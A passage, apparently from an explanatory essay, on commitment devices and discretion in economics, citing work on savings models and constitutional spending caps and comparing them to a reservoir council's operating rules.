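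Making changes slow or expensive can also help, even though it looks wasteful. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov correct two results in the savings model and show that the best arrangement sometimes makes people give up resources in return for a choice. A person with a real need may accept that loss when someone who is merely tempted would not. At the reservoir, the council might have to pay for an independent safety review before moving w outside its normal range.

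Governments face a similar problem with spending rules. Amador and colleagues suggest that their results could apply to a constitution that caps public spending, where citizens value the spending but the administration in power values it more. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to economic shocks that persist from one period to the next. They note that a constitution can't specify a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. Similarly, the reservoir engineers can't foresee every season, but they may know which choices no season would justify.
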